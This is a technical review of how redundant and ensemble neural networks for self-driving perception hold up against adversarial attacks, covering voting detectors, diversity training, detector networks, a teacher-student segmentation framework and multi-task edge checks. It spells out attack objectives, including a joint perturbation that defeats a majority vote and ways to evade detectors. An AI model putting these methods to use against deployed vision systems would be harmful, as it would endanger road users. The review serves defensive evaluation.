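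Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. For self-driving vehicles, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends using diverse components without assuming that they fail independently, and estimating the correlation between their failures from experimental data where possible.

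### What object detectors miss together

Such data now exist for neural networks, at least for ordinary errors. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven object detectors on images from the driving simulator CARLA and counted both missed objects and false detections as errors. For every pair of detectors, they reported the share of objects that at least one handled correctly and the share that both did.

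Together, these two figures give the pair's average error rate and the share of objects that both networks get wrong. The table compares that share with the highest share expected if the networks made errors independently at the same average rate.

| Pair of detectors | Average error rate | Both wrong, measured | Both wrong, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 18.8% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
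| RetinaNet and FCOS | 16.9% | 8.7% | 2.8% |
| FCOS and SSD | 19.6% | 7.1% | 3.9% |

The two YOLO detectors belong to the same family and share about three quarters of their errors. FCOS and SSD have different designs and share a little over a third. Choosing different designs therefore reduces shared errors considerably, but even FCOS and SSD, the most complementary of the 21 pairs tested, make almost twice as many joint errors as they would if their errors were independent.

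Adding detectors to the vote did not always improve the result. Nagao and Machida kept a detection if at least half of the detectors reported it, and scored each combination by mean average precision (mAP), the usual measure for object detection. YOLOv8n alone scored 0.522. Adding detectors one at a time gave 0.580 with two, 0.560 with three, 0.609 with four and 0.559 with five, the fifth being the weakest. RetinaNet alone scored 0.588, so only the four-detector vote beat it, by 0.021.

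### Three traffic-sign classifiers under attack

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) tested voting among three classifiers of different designs, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, against the one-step attack and a ten-step gradient attack with a bound of about 8 brightness levels. The table shows results for the ten-step attack on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. A severe error is one that could cause dangerous driving, such as reading a speed limit of 20 as 70.

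| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Severe errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.3% | 46.9% | 539 |
| VGG16 | 97.3% | 56.8% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.2% | 55.5% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 97.9% | 61.7% | 338 |
| Weighted average of probabilities | 98.4% | 62.2% | 48 |

The majority vote was about 15 points more accurate than AlexNet, the paper's baseline, but only 5 points more accurate than VGG16. It also made nearly three times as many severe errors as EfficientNetB0. This may be because the system used AlexNet's answer when all three networks disagreed. The weighted average did better because Gao and colleagues gave more weight to networks that made fewer dangerous mistakes. On a second set of signs, the majority vote kept 91.0% accuracy under the same attack, less than the 92.1% of EfficientNetB0 alone.

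The attack on the vote seems to have been weak. Raising the bound from 8 to about 13 levels lowered each network's accuracy by four to six points but left the majority vote at 61.7%. One of the warning signs listed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* is that a larger bound does not make the attack more successful.

The paper's other results suggest an explanation. Besides the two methods in the table, Gao and colleagues tested a weighted vote that counts each network's chosen class. On clean images from both datasets, this vote matched EfficientNetB0 on every reported measure, so EfficientNetB0 probably had enough weight to overrule the other two networks. Under attack, however, the weighted vote scored 60.7% on the German signs, compared with 55.5% for EfficientNetB0. Their scores should have matched if both had received the same attacked images. The vote probably received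 images computed against a different network, so part of its apparent advantage may come from an easier test. Gao and colleagues report no attack computed through all three networks together.

### How often attacks transfer

Separately trained networks tend to share ordinary errors, and they also tend to be fooled by the same adversarial inputs, as Carlini and Wagner's transfer attacks on digit classifiers showed. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on Ilyas and colleagues' explanation that training images contain faint patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to a person, and that networks trained on the same images tend to learn similar patterns. An attacker who changes those patterns can fool several networks at once.

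This resembles Knight and Leveson's result, in which separate programmers found the same parts of the problem hard. But a developer can train neural networks together and penalise them for sharing weaknesses.

### Making the wrong answers differ

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed a penalty called ADP, which encourages the networks to agree on the correct class but have different second choices. An attack that pushes one network towards its second choice would then be less likely to push the others to the same answer.

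For each network $k$, take the probabilities of the wrong classes and scale them to form a vector of length 1. Let $M$ be the matrix with these vectors as columns. The diversity is

$$D = \det(M^\top M)$$

which is 1 when the vectors are all at right angles and 0 when two of them coincide. With two networks it equals $1-s^2$, where $s$ is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Suppose one network gives pedestrian 0.95, rider 0.04 and road 0.01. A second network with the same probabilities gives a diversity of 0. If the second network instead gives rider 0.01 and road 0.04, the cosine is 0.47 and the diversity rises to 0.78, although both networks still identify the pedestrian with the same confidence.

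The networks train together to minimise

$$\sum_k \text{CE}(y, p_k) - \alpha\,H(\bar p) - \beta \ln D$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of their outputs and $H$ its entropy. The entropy term is necessary because cross-entropy alone rewards each network for putting all its probability on the correct class, which would leave no second choices to diversify.

For an ensemble of three small networks on CIFAR-10, ADP raised accuracy from 6.6% to 30.4% under a ten-step gradient attack limited to changes of about 5 brightness levels. The ensemble's error on clean images fell slightly, from 6.78% to 6.56%, although each individual network became a little less accurate. Training took only about 10% longer. Accuracy under attack was 26.8% with the entropy term alone, so the explicit diversity term accounts for less than 4 of the 24 points gained. But Pang and colleagues note that the entropy term also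 made the networks more diverse.

The attack was limited because each of its ten steps was only a tenth of the bound. A pixel that started at its original value could reach the edge of the permitted range only if every step went in the same direction, and with a random start some pixels could never reach it. ADP produced a much smaller gain, from 18.8% to 25.6% accuracy, against Carlini and Wagner's stronger optimisation attack at the setting that allowed the largest changes.

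Later tests were even less favourable. Yang and colleagues attacked individual members of an ADP ensemble with 50 larger steps and five random starts, at a bound of about 8 levels. Between 60% and 70% of the successful attacks on one member also fooled another. Yang and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues' re-examination of published defences as further evidence that ensembles trained this way remain highly vulnerable. GAL instead trains the networks to have gradients pointing in different directions, but one pair of its three networks shared more than 80% of attacks.

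### Making the weaknesses differ

Yang and colleagues' own method, DVERGE, works on the shared patterns directly. It starts with two training images, say a lorry $x$ and a cat $x_s$. It then looks for a slightly altered cat that produces the same internal features in network $j$ as the lorry does:

$$x'_j = \arg\min_z \big\|f_j^{\,l}(z) - f_j^{\,l}(x)\big\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

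Here $f_j^{\,l}$ is the output of layer $l$ in network $j$. A person still sees a cat, but network $j$ should classify the image as a lorry. Every other network $i$ then learns to call it a cat, by minimising

$$\sum_{j\ne i} \text{CE}\big(y_s,\; p_i(x'_j)\big)$$

where $y_s$ is the label "cat". The networks take turns, so each learns to ignore the patterns that fool the others. Adversarial training would teach a network to resist attacks on itself. DVERGE allows it to keep its weaknesses as long as the other networks do not share them.

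This training procedure nearly eliminated the transfer of attacks between networks in the ensemble. Of the attacks that fooled one of three networks, only 3 to 6% fooled another, so a majority vote would rarely fail if an attacker could target just one member. The ensemble's accuracy on clean inputs was close to that of an ordinary ensemble, and adding more networks made it more robust. Training takes about as much computation as adversarial training, since every batch requires an iterated search for each network.

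An attacker who knows all the weights can attack the networks together, and Yang and colleagues describe the ensemble's robustness to white-box attacks as "still quite low". This is compatible with the low transfer rates because a transfer test uses only perturbations found by attacking one network, while a joint attack searches for any perturbation that works on several. Two networks can differ greatly in their most obvious weaknesses and still share a less obvious one.

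Yang and colleagues then added adversarial training to DVERGE. With five networks, the combination was more accurate than adversarial training alone on clean images and under transfer attacks, but less accurate under white-box attacks with larger perturbations. They attribute the weaker result to the networks' limited capacity, since learning a varied set of fragile patterns leaves less of it for robust ones. So DVERGE is most useful when the attacker cannot obtain the weights. The researchers acknowledge that it depends on adversarial training to resist white-box attacks and on ordinary computer security to keep the system's details secret.

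### Adding networks that only check

Some of the redundant networks can detect attacks instead of classifying the image. In *CuRTAIL*, Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues leave the original classifier unchanged and add detector networks called defenders. Each defender learns how the features at one layer of the classifier are distributed for normal images, and flags a new image if its features fall in a region where those of normal images are rare. As in voting, the argument is that an attacker has to deceive all the defenders at once. A defender that detects an attack cannot supply the correct class.

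*Safe Machine Learning and Defeating Adversarial Attacks*, by Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, describes training later defenders to catch what earlier ones miss. The aim is for the defenders to be negatively correlated, so that an image that deceives one looks especially suspicious to another. Against attackers who did not know about the defence, sixteen defenders gave an attacked image a higher risk score than a clean one about 99% of the time on MNIST and 91 to 97% of the time on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a single defender did so 82 to 91% of the time.

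Rouhani and colleagues also tested an adaptive version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST at two alarm thresholds. The attacker had full knowledge of the defenders.

| Defenders | Attacks stopped, cautious threshold | False alarms | Attacks stopped, sensitive threshold | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 2.9% | 46% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 53% | 4.4% | 63% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 64% | 6.1% | 69% | 16.2% |
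| 8 | 65% | 7.8% | 81% | 21.9% |
| 16 | 66% | 8.4% | 84% | 27.6% |

At the cautious threshold, 34% of attacks got past all sixteen defenders. If each defender had caught 43% of attacks independently, only about one in 8,000 would have. Going from four defenders to sixteen stopped just 2% more of the attacks, because the attacker could search for images that all of them accept. The sensitive threshold stops more attacks but flags more than a quarter of clean images, which at 20 frames a second means between five and six false alarms every second.

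Sixteen defenders forced the attacker to make larger changes, raising the Euclidean distance from the original image by 38% at the cautious threshold and 57% at the sensitive one. These increases are not unusual, since Carlini and Wagner needed increases of up to 86% to evade other detectors on MNIST. Rouhani and colleagues left out the defenders that inspect the raw image, which could not be attacked by gradient, and suggest that these would catch heavily altered images. Each defender takes as much computation as the classifier it protects, so a system with sixteen needs about seventeen times the computation of the classifier alone. Running them in parallel saves time but still requires hardware for all of them.

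### Is a student a poor second voter?

Distillation and diversity training have opposite effects. A student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, including those for wrong classes, while ADP trains networks to differ in the probabilities they give wrong classes. DVERGE trains each network to ignore patterns that mislead the others, but a student might learn the patterns that mislead its teacher because they affect the teacher's output. A teacher and its student will therefore probably fail on the same inputs more often than two networks trained separately.

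Similarity between student and teacher would matter more in a vote than in a two-network alarm. If a student copied its teacher perfectly, the two would always form a majority, and a third network could never change the result. If the teacher failed 10% of the time ($p=0.1$), so would the vote, even if the third network's errors were completely independent. The same concern applies to a 2020 scheme that takes a majority vote among a fixed teacher, a fixed student and a student that keeps changing.

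It is less clear how much worse a student is than a separately trained network. Separately trained networks already share many weaknesses, so distillation may not add many more. Students also copy their teachers imperfectly, especially when the two have different designs, as in Rojas's detector.

The closest measurements are the shares of attacks that Lee and Chung counted as transferable, which varied widely between teachers. But an attack could count as transferable even if the teacher still classified the input correctly. Lee and Chung also transferred the attacks from student to teacher, whereas an attacker might start with either network.

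A direct test would be to attack the teacher and count how often the same images fool its student, repeat the count for a network of the same design as the student but trained only on labels, and then attack each pair jointly. Lee and Chung did not make this comparison, and Yang and colleagues did not include distilled students in their transfer tests. Without this comparison, the claim that a student is a worse second voter is inferred from how distillation works rather than measured.

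## A fixed teacher, a fixed student and a student that keeps changing

A student that copies its teacher closely is probably a poor voter, because it tends to fail where the teacher fails. Researchers at TU Braunschweig and Volkswagen tried to avoid this by adding a second student, which is trained to differ from one of the other two networks and keeps changing while the car is driving. *On the Robustness of Redundant Teacher-Student Frameworks for Semantic Segmentation* (Bär, Hüger and colleagues, 2019) introduced the three-network framework, and *Robust Semantic Segmentation by Redundant Networks With a Layer-Specific Loss Contribution* (Bär, Klingner and colleagues, 2020) added a vote that corrects errors. The framework is the most concrete version of the "intelligent redundancy" that the group recommended in 2021.

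### What each network does

The framework has a static teacher T, a static student S and an adapting student A, and all three segment the same camera image. The weights of T and S stay fixed, so an attacker who obtains a copy can study them for as long as necessary. A's weights change while the car operates, so a copy of A goes out of date. In their 2021 article, Bär and colleagues assume that this gives protection.

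Nobody labels the images a car records on the road, so A can't learn from true labels as it drives. It could learn from the teacher's segmentation instead, but if it learned only to match T, it would become more like T with every frame and would probably share more of T's weaknesses.

Ordinary feature matching, which Takahashi and colleagues use in adversarial distillation, rewards a student for bringing its internal features closer to the teacher's. Inverse feature matching (IFM), the loss introduced in 2019, rewards the student for moving them away. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, describe the adapting student, A, as one that explicitly tries to become different from another model in the ensemble. A therefore has to reach a good segmentation using different features.

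One reason to work on features is that attacked images produce noise-like patterns in them at several layers of a network, as Xie and others found in research that Bär and colleagues cite. If A relies on different features from S, a perturbation tuned to S may disturb A less.

Distance between features does not guarantee this. If we shuffle the 64 feature maps in a layer of S and rewire the next layer to match, the new network gives exactly the same output as S on every image, clean or attacked, yet its features look very different when compared map by map. A loss that measured only this distance would reward the shuffle. DVERGE avoids the problem because it trains each network on images that fool the others. With IFM, only testing it with attacks can show whether the differences protect anything.

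The 2020 version made the loss layer-dependent, so some layers contribute more than others. Bär and colleagues report that this improved the adapting student's mIoU by more than 20 points over previous work. A gain that large suggests that performance depends heavily on which layers the training pushes apart, and how hard.

The framework also needs more computation than a single network. A training step takes very roughly three times as much computation as segmenting one image. If all three networks were ICNets and A trained on every frame, the system would need about five times as much computation as one ICNet. The graphics card that ran ICNet at 19 frames a second would then run the system at about four. Training A on fewer frames would reduce the computation, but A would also change more slowly.

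### Correcting errors by vote

The 2020 scheme both detects and corrects errors. With three segmentations, a majority vote can do both at each pixel. If T labels a pixel as road while S and A label it as pedestrian, the vote labels it as pedestrian, and the disagreement suggests that T is wrong.

Bär and colleagues report that the correction virtually always performs as well as the best network that was not under attack. A majority vote alone does not guarantee this. An undefended network under a white-box attack is usually wrong at nearly every pixel. When it is, the majority is right only where both of the other networks are right, so it can't label more pixels correctly than the weaker of the two. The vote could match the better one only if the two were right at nearly the same pixels, or if the system had an extra rule for pixels where all three networks disagree. Such a rule works best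 if the system can identify the compromised network, so the quality of the correction may depend on how well the system detects attacks.

### What the percentages measure

The 2019 paper reports its main result as a ratio, which Bär and colleagues define in the 2021 article as

$$Q = \frac{\text{mIoU}_{\text{adv}}}{\text{mIoU}_{\text{clean}}}$$

For adversarial inputs computed on the static student, this ratio rose from about 35% to about 80% on Cityscapes. The ratio doesn't measure how accurate the network is on clean images. A network that scores 50 on clean images and 40 under attack has a ratio of 80%, while one that scores 75 and 45 has a ratio of only 60%, although it is better in both conditions. A network that labels every pixel as road has a ratio of 100%, because no attack can change its output, but its mIoU is below 2% if road fills a third of the pixels.

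This matters for the framework because a student trained to be different may lose accuracy on clean images. The 2019 paper describes segmentation quality as "reasonably high", while the 2020 paper puts it at about the original level. These descriptions and the 20-point improvement are consistent with the first version having given up a fair amount of accuracy for its high ratio.

The 2020 results are easier to interpret because they are absolute scores. The corrected output had an mIoU of about 75.7% on clean images and about 50% under the strongest attacks, compared with 1 to 2% without the correction. The score under attack was about 66% of the clean score, lower than the 80% in 2019. The lower ratio does not mean that the framework got worse, because the strongest 2020 attacks left almost nothing of the clean score before correction, whereas the 2019 attacks still left about a third.

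An mIoU of 50% is far better than 2%, but the system has still lost about 26 points, the same loss as if six or seven of the 19 classes had dropped to zero. The average does not show whether pedestrians are among the classes that got worse.

Both results also depend on what the attacker knew. Bär and colleagues built the 2019 attacks from knowledge of the static models, so they were transfer attacks against the adapting student. The 2020 result compares the corrected output with "the best non-attacked network", so at least one network was not used to compute the attacks. The 50% therefore mainly measures how well one network handles images altered to fool another. An attacker trying to defeat the vote would target that network too.

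### An attacker who ignores the moving student

Two of the three networks never change, and two votes make a majority. An attacker who has copies of T and S could look for one perturbation that fools both and leave A alone. To erase pedestrians, the attacker would first construct a false segmentation without them, as Metzen and colleagues did. Let $c_i$ be the false class at pixel $i$, and let $T_i$ and $S_i$ be the class probabilities that the two networks compute there. The attacker then solves

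$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \sum_i \Big[\text{CE}\big(c_i,\,T_i(x+\delta)\big) + \text{CE}\big(c_i,\,S_i(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

If the attack succeeds, the teacher T and the fixed student S both label the pedestrian as road, so a majority vote accepts that label whatever the changing student A outputs. A's changing weights don't prevent this because the attack never uses them. A single perturbation is more likely to fool both T and S if S is a close copy of T.

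Halmosi and colleagues say that detectors of this kind are useful in practice but are not "hard defenses", because an attacker can construct an input that misleads several models at once. They add that the detectors' designers acknowledge this.

A would still disagree with the other two about the pedestrian, so the system could raise an alarm even though the vote gave the wrong class. To avoid the alarm, the attacker would have to fool A as well, and A's changing weights could make that harder. A may therefore be more useful as a detector than as a voter. The designers could let A overrule T and S, but then A's ordinary mistakes would also have more effect on the result.

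### The case for a moving target

The idea is most promising against attacks that someone prepares in advance, such as universal patterns. In their 2021 tests on ICNet, Bär and colleagues computed one with a method called Fast Feature Fool, which needs the network's weights but no images at all. It searches for a pattern $r$ that minimises

$$-\log \prod_{\ell} \|f_\ell(r)\|_2$$

where $f_\ell(r)$ is the output of layer $\ell$ when the network receives the pattern by itself. The pattern that results makes every layer respond as strongly as possible. At a bound of 10 brightness levels, the same pattern removed pedestrians or cars from the segmentation in all four of their example scenes.

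Such a pattern works because the network in the car is the same as the one the attacker studied. If the student in the car has since changed, the pattern may no longer work. Students in different cars would also encounter different streets and could become different from one another, so an attacker who took one car apart would learn less about the others. This would benefit a manufacturer, because a pattern that works on every car of a model is much more dangerous than one that works on a single car.

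There is some evidence that training networks to differ can reduce the transfer of attacks between them, since DVERGE nearly eliminated it between the networks it trained. An attacker who wants to erase only the pedestrians also needs precise control over the output, and Metzen and colleagues' pattern did not give that control when transferred to another network.

However, the attacker may not need A's exact weights. A still has to segment the same kinds of street correctly, which limits how much it can change, and some of its weaknesses may persist as the weights change. An attacker can search for these by computing a perturbation that works on many possible versions of A at once. Carlini and Wagner defeated the detector based on random dropout in much the same way.

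Other defences that change at run time have done badly in careful tests. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined a range of them for image classification. These defences run an optimisation when an image arrives and adjust either the image or the network before giving an answer. None clearly improved on a fixed network, and some made the network they were supposed to protect weaker, while also adding computation. ("Adaptive" describes the defence here, not the attack.)

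These results are stronger evidence against the general idea than against this framework. Croce and colleagues tested classifiers, whereas the framework segments images and has two other networks beside the changing one. A's weights also depend on everything the car has seen, which an attacker may not know. But if A segments each frame before learning from it, A is a fixed network for that frame, and an attacker who knew its current weights could attack it like any other. A's changing weights therefore protect it only if the attacker doesn't know them, and if not knowing them is enough to make an attack fail.

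### Stronger attacks on segmentation networks

Researchers have developed better attacks on segmentation since 2020. One problem with the older ones is that they average the loss over all pixels. A pixel that the network already gets wrong has a large loss, so the attack spends much of its effort making wrong pixels more wrong. SegPGD, by Gu and colleagues, divides the pixels into two groups and weights them differently:

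$$L_t = \frac{1-\lambda_t}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}} \text{CE}_i \;+\; \frac{\lambda_t}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}} \text{CE}_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels, $\text{CE}_i$ is the loss at pixel $i$, and $\lambda_t$ starts at zero and increases with each step $t$. The first steps work only on pixels that the network still classifies correctly. Later steps also include misclassified pixels, which keeps them from reverting to the correct class.

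Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, attacked the internal features instead of the output. Many segmentation networks consist of a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a head, which turns them into classes. Their attack uses only the backbone $f^b$ and solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \cos\big(f^b(x+\delta),\,z\big)$$

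where $z$ is a random vector. The features move towards a direction that has nothing to do with the scene, so the head has little useful information left. A second version attacks the features and the output together, and on some networks it was far more effective than either the first version or ordinary projected gradient descent.

Halmosi and Jelasity used these attacks to re-examine DDC-AT, Xu and colleagues' adversarial training method for segmentation. Its networks had appeared fairly robust. Halmosi and Jelasity conclude that they were not robust at all and that the training had only made their gradients harder to use, the same fault as in defensive distillation. Attacking internal features and running each attack for many steps were both crucial in showing this.

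Their paper also shows how fragile an undefended segmentation network can be. On one randomly chosen image, a change of no more than 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1 made a normally trained network mislabel 99.18% of the pixels. The change was less than a third of one brightness level out of 255, so storing the image in whole levels would round it away and this exact attack would fail in practice. But the usual bound of 8 levels allows changes almost thirty times as large.

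The 2024 study extended the tests to 22 models trained to be robust, either by their designers or by the researchers using the same methods. Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks on every image, some for 200 or 300 steps, and kept the most damaging one. The table shows their results on Cityscapes for PSPNet, with a bound of 8 brightness levels. "Half" and "all" give the share of attacked images in each training batch.

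| Training method | Correct pixels, clean | Correct pixels, attacked | mIoU, clean | mIoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.09% | 0.00% | 66.28% | 0.00% |
| DDC-AT, half | 92.80% | 0.01% | 63.90% | 0.01% |
| Projected gradient descent, half | 92.52% | 0.03% | 61.85% | 0.04% |
| SegPGD, half | 91.77% | 0.01% | 59.71% | 0.01% |
| Projected gradient descent, all | 83.83% | 51.45% | 32.74% | 16.37% |
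| SegPGD, all | 83.32% | 69.84% | 31.19% | 20.29% |

The networks trained on half clean and half attacked images kept most of their accuracy on clean images but had no robustness. Halmosi and colleagues had suspected this from the start, because robust image classifiers nearly always lose accuracy on clean images and these networks had lost very little. Halmosi and colleagues trained the SegPGD networks themselves because the originals were not public, so the SegPGD rows may not match Gu and colleagues' models exactly. They used the published networks for DDC-AT.

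Training only on attacked images (last row) gave some robustness but halved the mIoU on clean images. This result also shows that the ratio of attacked to clean mIoU can be misleading. The model kept 65% of its clean score under attack, almost the same as the three-network framework's 66%, but its mIoU under attack was 20.29%, compared with about 50% for the framework.

If the framework kept its 50% under attacks as strong as these, it would be far better than any network in the table. But Halmosi and colleagues attacked each network directly with ten methods, while the framework's result relies on a network that the attack did not target. The framework's clean accuracy hardly fell, as happened with the networks that turned out to have no robustness. This is only a reason for caution, because several networks together might avoid a trade-off that a single network can't.

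### Small objects and averages

In the last row of the table, the network labelled almost 70% of the pixels correctly under attack but scored only 20% on mIoU. This may be because large classes such as road can account for most of the correct pixels, while mIoU gives every class the same weight.

Even mIoU can hide the loss of small objects. The usual version pools each class's pixels over the whole test set before computing the score, so a large pedestrian counts for more than a small one. Suppose a nearby pedestrian fills 100,000 pixels in one image and a distant pedestrian fills 500 in another. A network that finds the first and completely misses the second scores 99.5% for the class when the pixels are pooled, but 50% when each image is scored separately and the two scores are averaged.

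Halmosi and colleagues recommend reporting the average over images as well, and found that it often gave a different result. The models that labelled the most pixels correctly under attack, which Croce and others had trained on everyday photographs, scored poorly on this measure. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that these models stay accurate on large objects but not on small ones. The framework's published mIoU of about 50% could hide the same problem with small objects, such as distant pedestrians.

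### Testing the part that moves

An adaptive test of the framework could start with the joint attack on T and S, which requires no knowledge of A. If that attack defeats the vote, the vote hardly needs further testing, but testers would still need to check whether A raises an alarm.

The next attacker would have A's current weights too and attack all three networks together. This shows how much the networks differ at one moment, but movement plays no part in it. To measure what movement adds, the attacker should know A's starting weights and the rule by which it adapts, but not the images the car has seen. The attacker could run the same rule on other street footage to produce $K$ possible versions of the student, $A^1$ to $A^K$, and look for one perturbation that works on all of them:

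$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \sum_i \Big[\text{CE}\big(c_i, T_i\big) + \text{CE}\big(c_i, S_i\big) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{CE}\big(c_i, A^k_i\big)\Big]$$

with every network receiving $x+\delta$. The tester would then apply the perturbation to a system whose student had adapted to different footage. For comparison, the same attack should face a system in which someone has switched the adaptation off. If both systems do equally well, the benefit comes from having different networks, and the manufacturer could save the cost of training one in the car.

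Another useful test would measure how quickly an attack stops working. A tester could compute a perturbation against A at one moment, let A adapt, and try the same perturbation again after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 frames. Rojas's attack on a teacher-student detector took about 100 seconds per image, which is 2,000 frames at 20 frames a second. If an attack on A took as long and still worked after 10,000 frames, the student would be changing too slowly to stop it. A universal pattern or a sticker would have to stay effective for much longer, perhaps weeks, so the student's changes are more likely to defeat those.

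Adaptation may also give the attacker a new way to avoid detection. Suppose A learns from T's segmentations, and an attack makes T label a pedestrian as road. Every attacked frame then trains A to make the same mistake. An attacker who controls the camera data for several minutes might be able to make A agree with T, and the alarm would stop. A test should therefore include long attacked sequences, followed by clean images to check whether A has learned anything wrong.

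The experience with DDC-AT suggests that all of these tests should use several different attacks, run each for hundreds of steps, and also target the networks' internal features, which IFM is supposed to make different. Halmosi and Jelasity say that changes above about 0.015, or four brightness levels, are already visible to a person, so results with a bound of four levels would be useful beside those with the usual eight. The results should give clean and attacked mIoU separately, the score for pedestrians, the share of attacks detected and the rate of false alarms.

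The 2020 paper is a follow-up by the group that designed the framework, and no independent replication has been found. Bär's project page, *Adversarial Robustness of Teacher-Student Networks*, lists only the 2019 paper, which came second in the workshop's best paper contest. Halmosi and colleagues discuss the framework but did not include it among the models they re-evaluated. Researchers can now use *TUBSRobustCheck*, a toolbox from the Braunschweig group, to test segmentation networks against individual and universal perturbations and ordinary image corruptions. It could help with the attacks on the two fixed networks, but testing the third would also require simulating how the student changes on the road.

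## Checking one camera image with several tasks

The framework with the changing student runs three networks on the same task, but a car's perception system already has to perform several tasks, such as segmenting the scene and estimating the depth at each pixel. A single network often does both. Its encoder turns the image into features, and a separate decoder for each task turns those features into an output. Both outputs describe the same scene, so the system can check one against the other without a second camera.

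Researchers have made two claims about running several perception tasks on one camera image. The first is that an attack makes the tasks' outputs disagree, so the disagreement can be used to detect the attack. The second is that training a network on several tasks makes it harder to fool. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a network that is easy to fool can still produce outputs that disagree under attack.

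### Edges that should line up

Where a pedestrian stands in front of a wall, the colour usually changes at the pedestrian's outline, the class changes from pedestrian to wall, and the distance jumps. Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, built a detector on this agreement. It compares each pixel with its neighbours to extract three edge maps:

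- In the image, an edge is the difference in colour, averaged over the three colour channels.
- In the segmentation, an edge is 1 where two neighbouring pixels have different classes and 0 elsewhere.
- In the depth map, an edge is the difference in inverse distance, after scaling by the average for the image.

Inverse distance gives nearby objects much more weight. A pedestrian 5 metres away in front of a wall at 10 metres produces a difference of 0.1 before scaling. With the pedestrian at 50 metres and the wall at 55, they are still 5 metres apart, but the difference is only 0.0018.

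The detector then compares each pair of edge maps by structural similarity, a standard measure of whether two images have the same local pattern:

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance within a small window, $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance, and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The result, averaged over all windows, is 1 for identical maps. Each of the three pairs has its own threshold, and the detector raises an alarm when at least two pairs score below their thresholds. Klingner and colleagues set the thresholds so that 5% of clean images raise an alarm, which at 20 frames a second means one false alarm a second on average.

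Even on clean images, the edges agree only moderately. On KITTI, a dataset of street scenes filmed from a car, the average edge similarity was 0.20 between image and segmentation, 0.34 between image and depth, and 0.41 between segmentation and depth. Shadows and textures produce edges in the image where neither the class nor the distance changes.

Klingner and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that rewards agreement:

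$$J = J_{\text{seg}} + J_{\text{depth}} + \mu J_{\text{con}}$$

$J_{\text{con}}$ is 1 minus the average similarity over the three pairs. It uses class probabilities instead of final classes, since picking the most probable class leaves no usable gradient. With a small weight of 0.003, the three similarities rose to 0.21, 0.36 and 0.44. Detection of the one-step attack, averaged over six attack strengths, rose from 53% to 59% on KITTI and from 70% to 75% on Cityscapes. Applying a stronger version of the loss to a single pair worked less well. It raised the similarity between image and depth to 0.52, but that between segmentation and depth fell to 0.24, presumably because the depth map had begun to follow shadows and textures.

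### How strong the attack has to be

The paper's headline figure, detection of up to 100% of attacked images, applies to strong attacks. Attack strength in the table is the root-mean-square change in brightness levels. For the one-step attack, this equals the perturbation bound because every pixel value changes by the same amount.

| Images and perturbation | Strength 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
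| Cityscapes, one-step attack | 9% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cityscapes, projected gradient descent | 10% | 37% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Cityscapes, random noise | 11% | 49% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| KITTI, one-step attack | 6% | 11% | 42% | 97% | 100% |
| KITTI, projected gradient descent | 6% | 5% | 31% | 71% | 96% |
| KITTI, random noise | 6% | 12% | 49% | 96% | 100% |

At strength 1, the detector flags attacked images hardly more often than clean ones. On KITTI, it missed 29% of the iterated attacks at strength 8, although Klingner and colleagues write that it reliably detects all perturbations from that strength upwards. They suggest using the detector against strong perturbations and robust training against those below about 4 to 8. They acknowledge, though, that projected gradient descent at strength 4 can fool the network to a large degree without raising an alarm.

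The detector also flags random noise about as often as it flags attacks. Noise adds faint edges to smooth surfaces such as road and sky, and two of the three comparisons include the image, so noise alone could produce enough votes to flag it. This would be a nuisance on dark roads, where cameras produce more noise. Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt (2020), in *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*, found that a similar network kept 87.5% of its clean mIoU on Cityscapes under noise of strength 4. The 2022 detector would flag nearly every such image, even though the segmentation was still mostly usable.

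### Attacking both tasks and the check

The 2022 paper includes an attacker who knows about the detector. This attacker maximises

$$J_{\text{depth}} + J_{\text{seg}} - \tilde\mu J_{\text{con}}$$

and so tries to spoil both outputs while keeping their edges in agreement with each other and with the image. At strength 4 on Cityscapes, the detector caught 85% of attacks on segmentation alone, 84% of attacks on both tasks, and 83% when the attacker also aimed for agreement with a weight of 1. On KITTI the rates were 31%, 26% and 28%. The attack on depth alone was the hardest to detect, at 75% on Cityscapes and 16% on KITTI.

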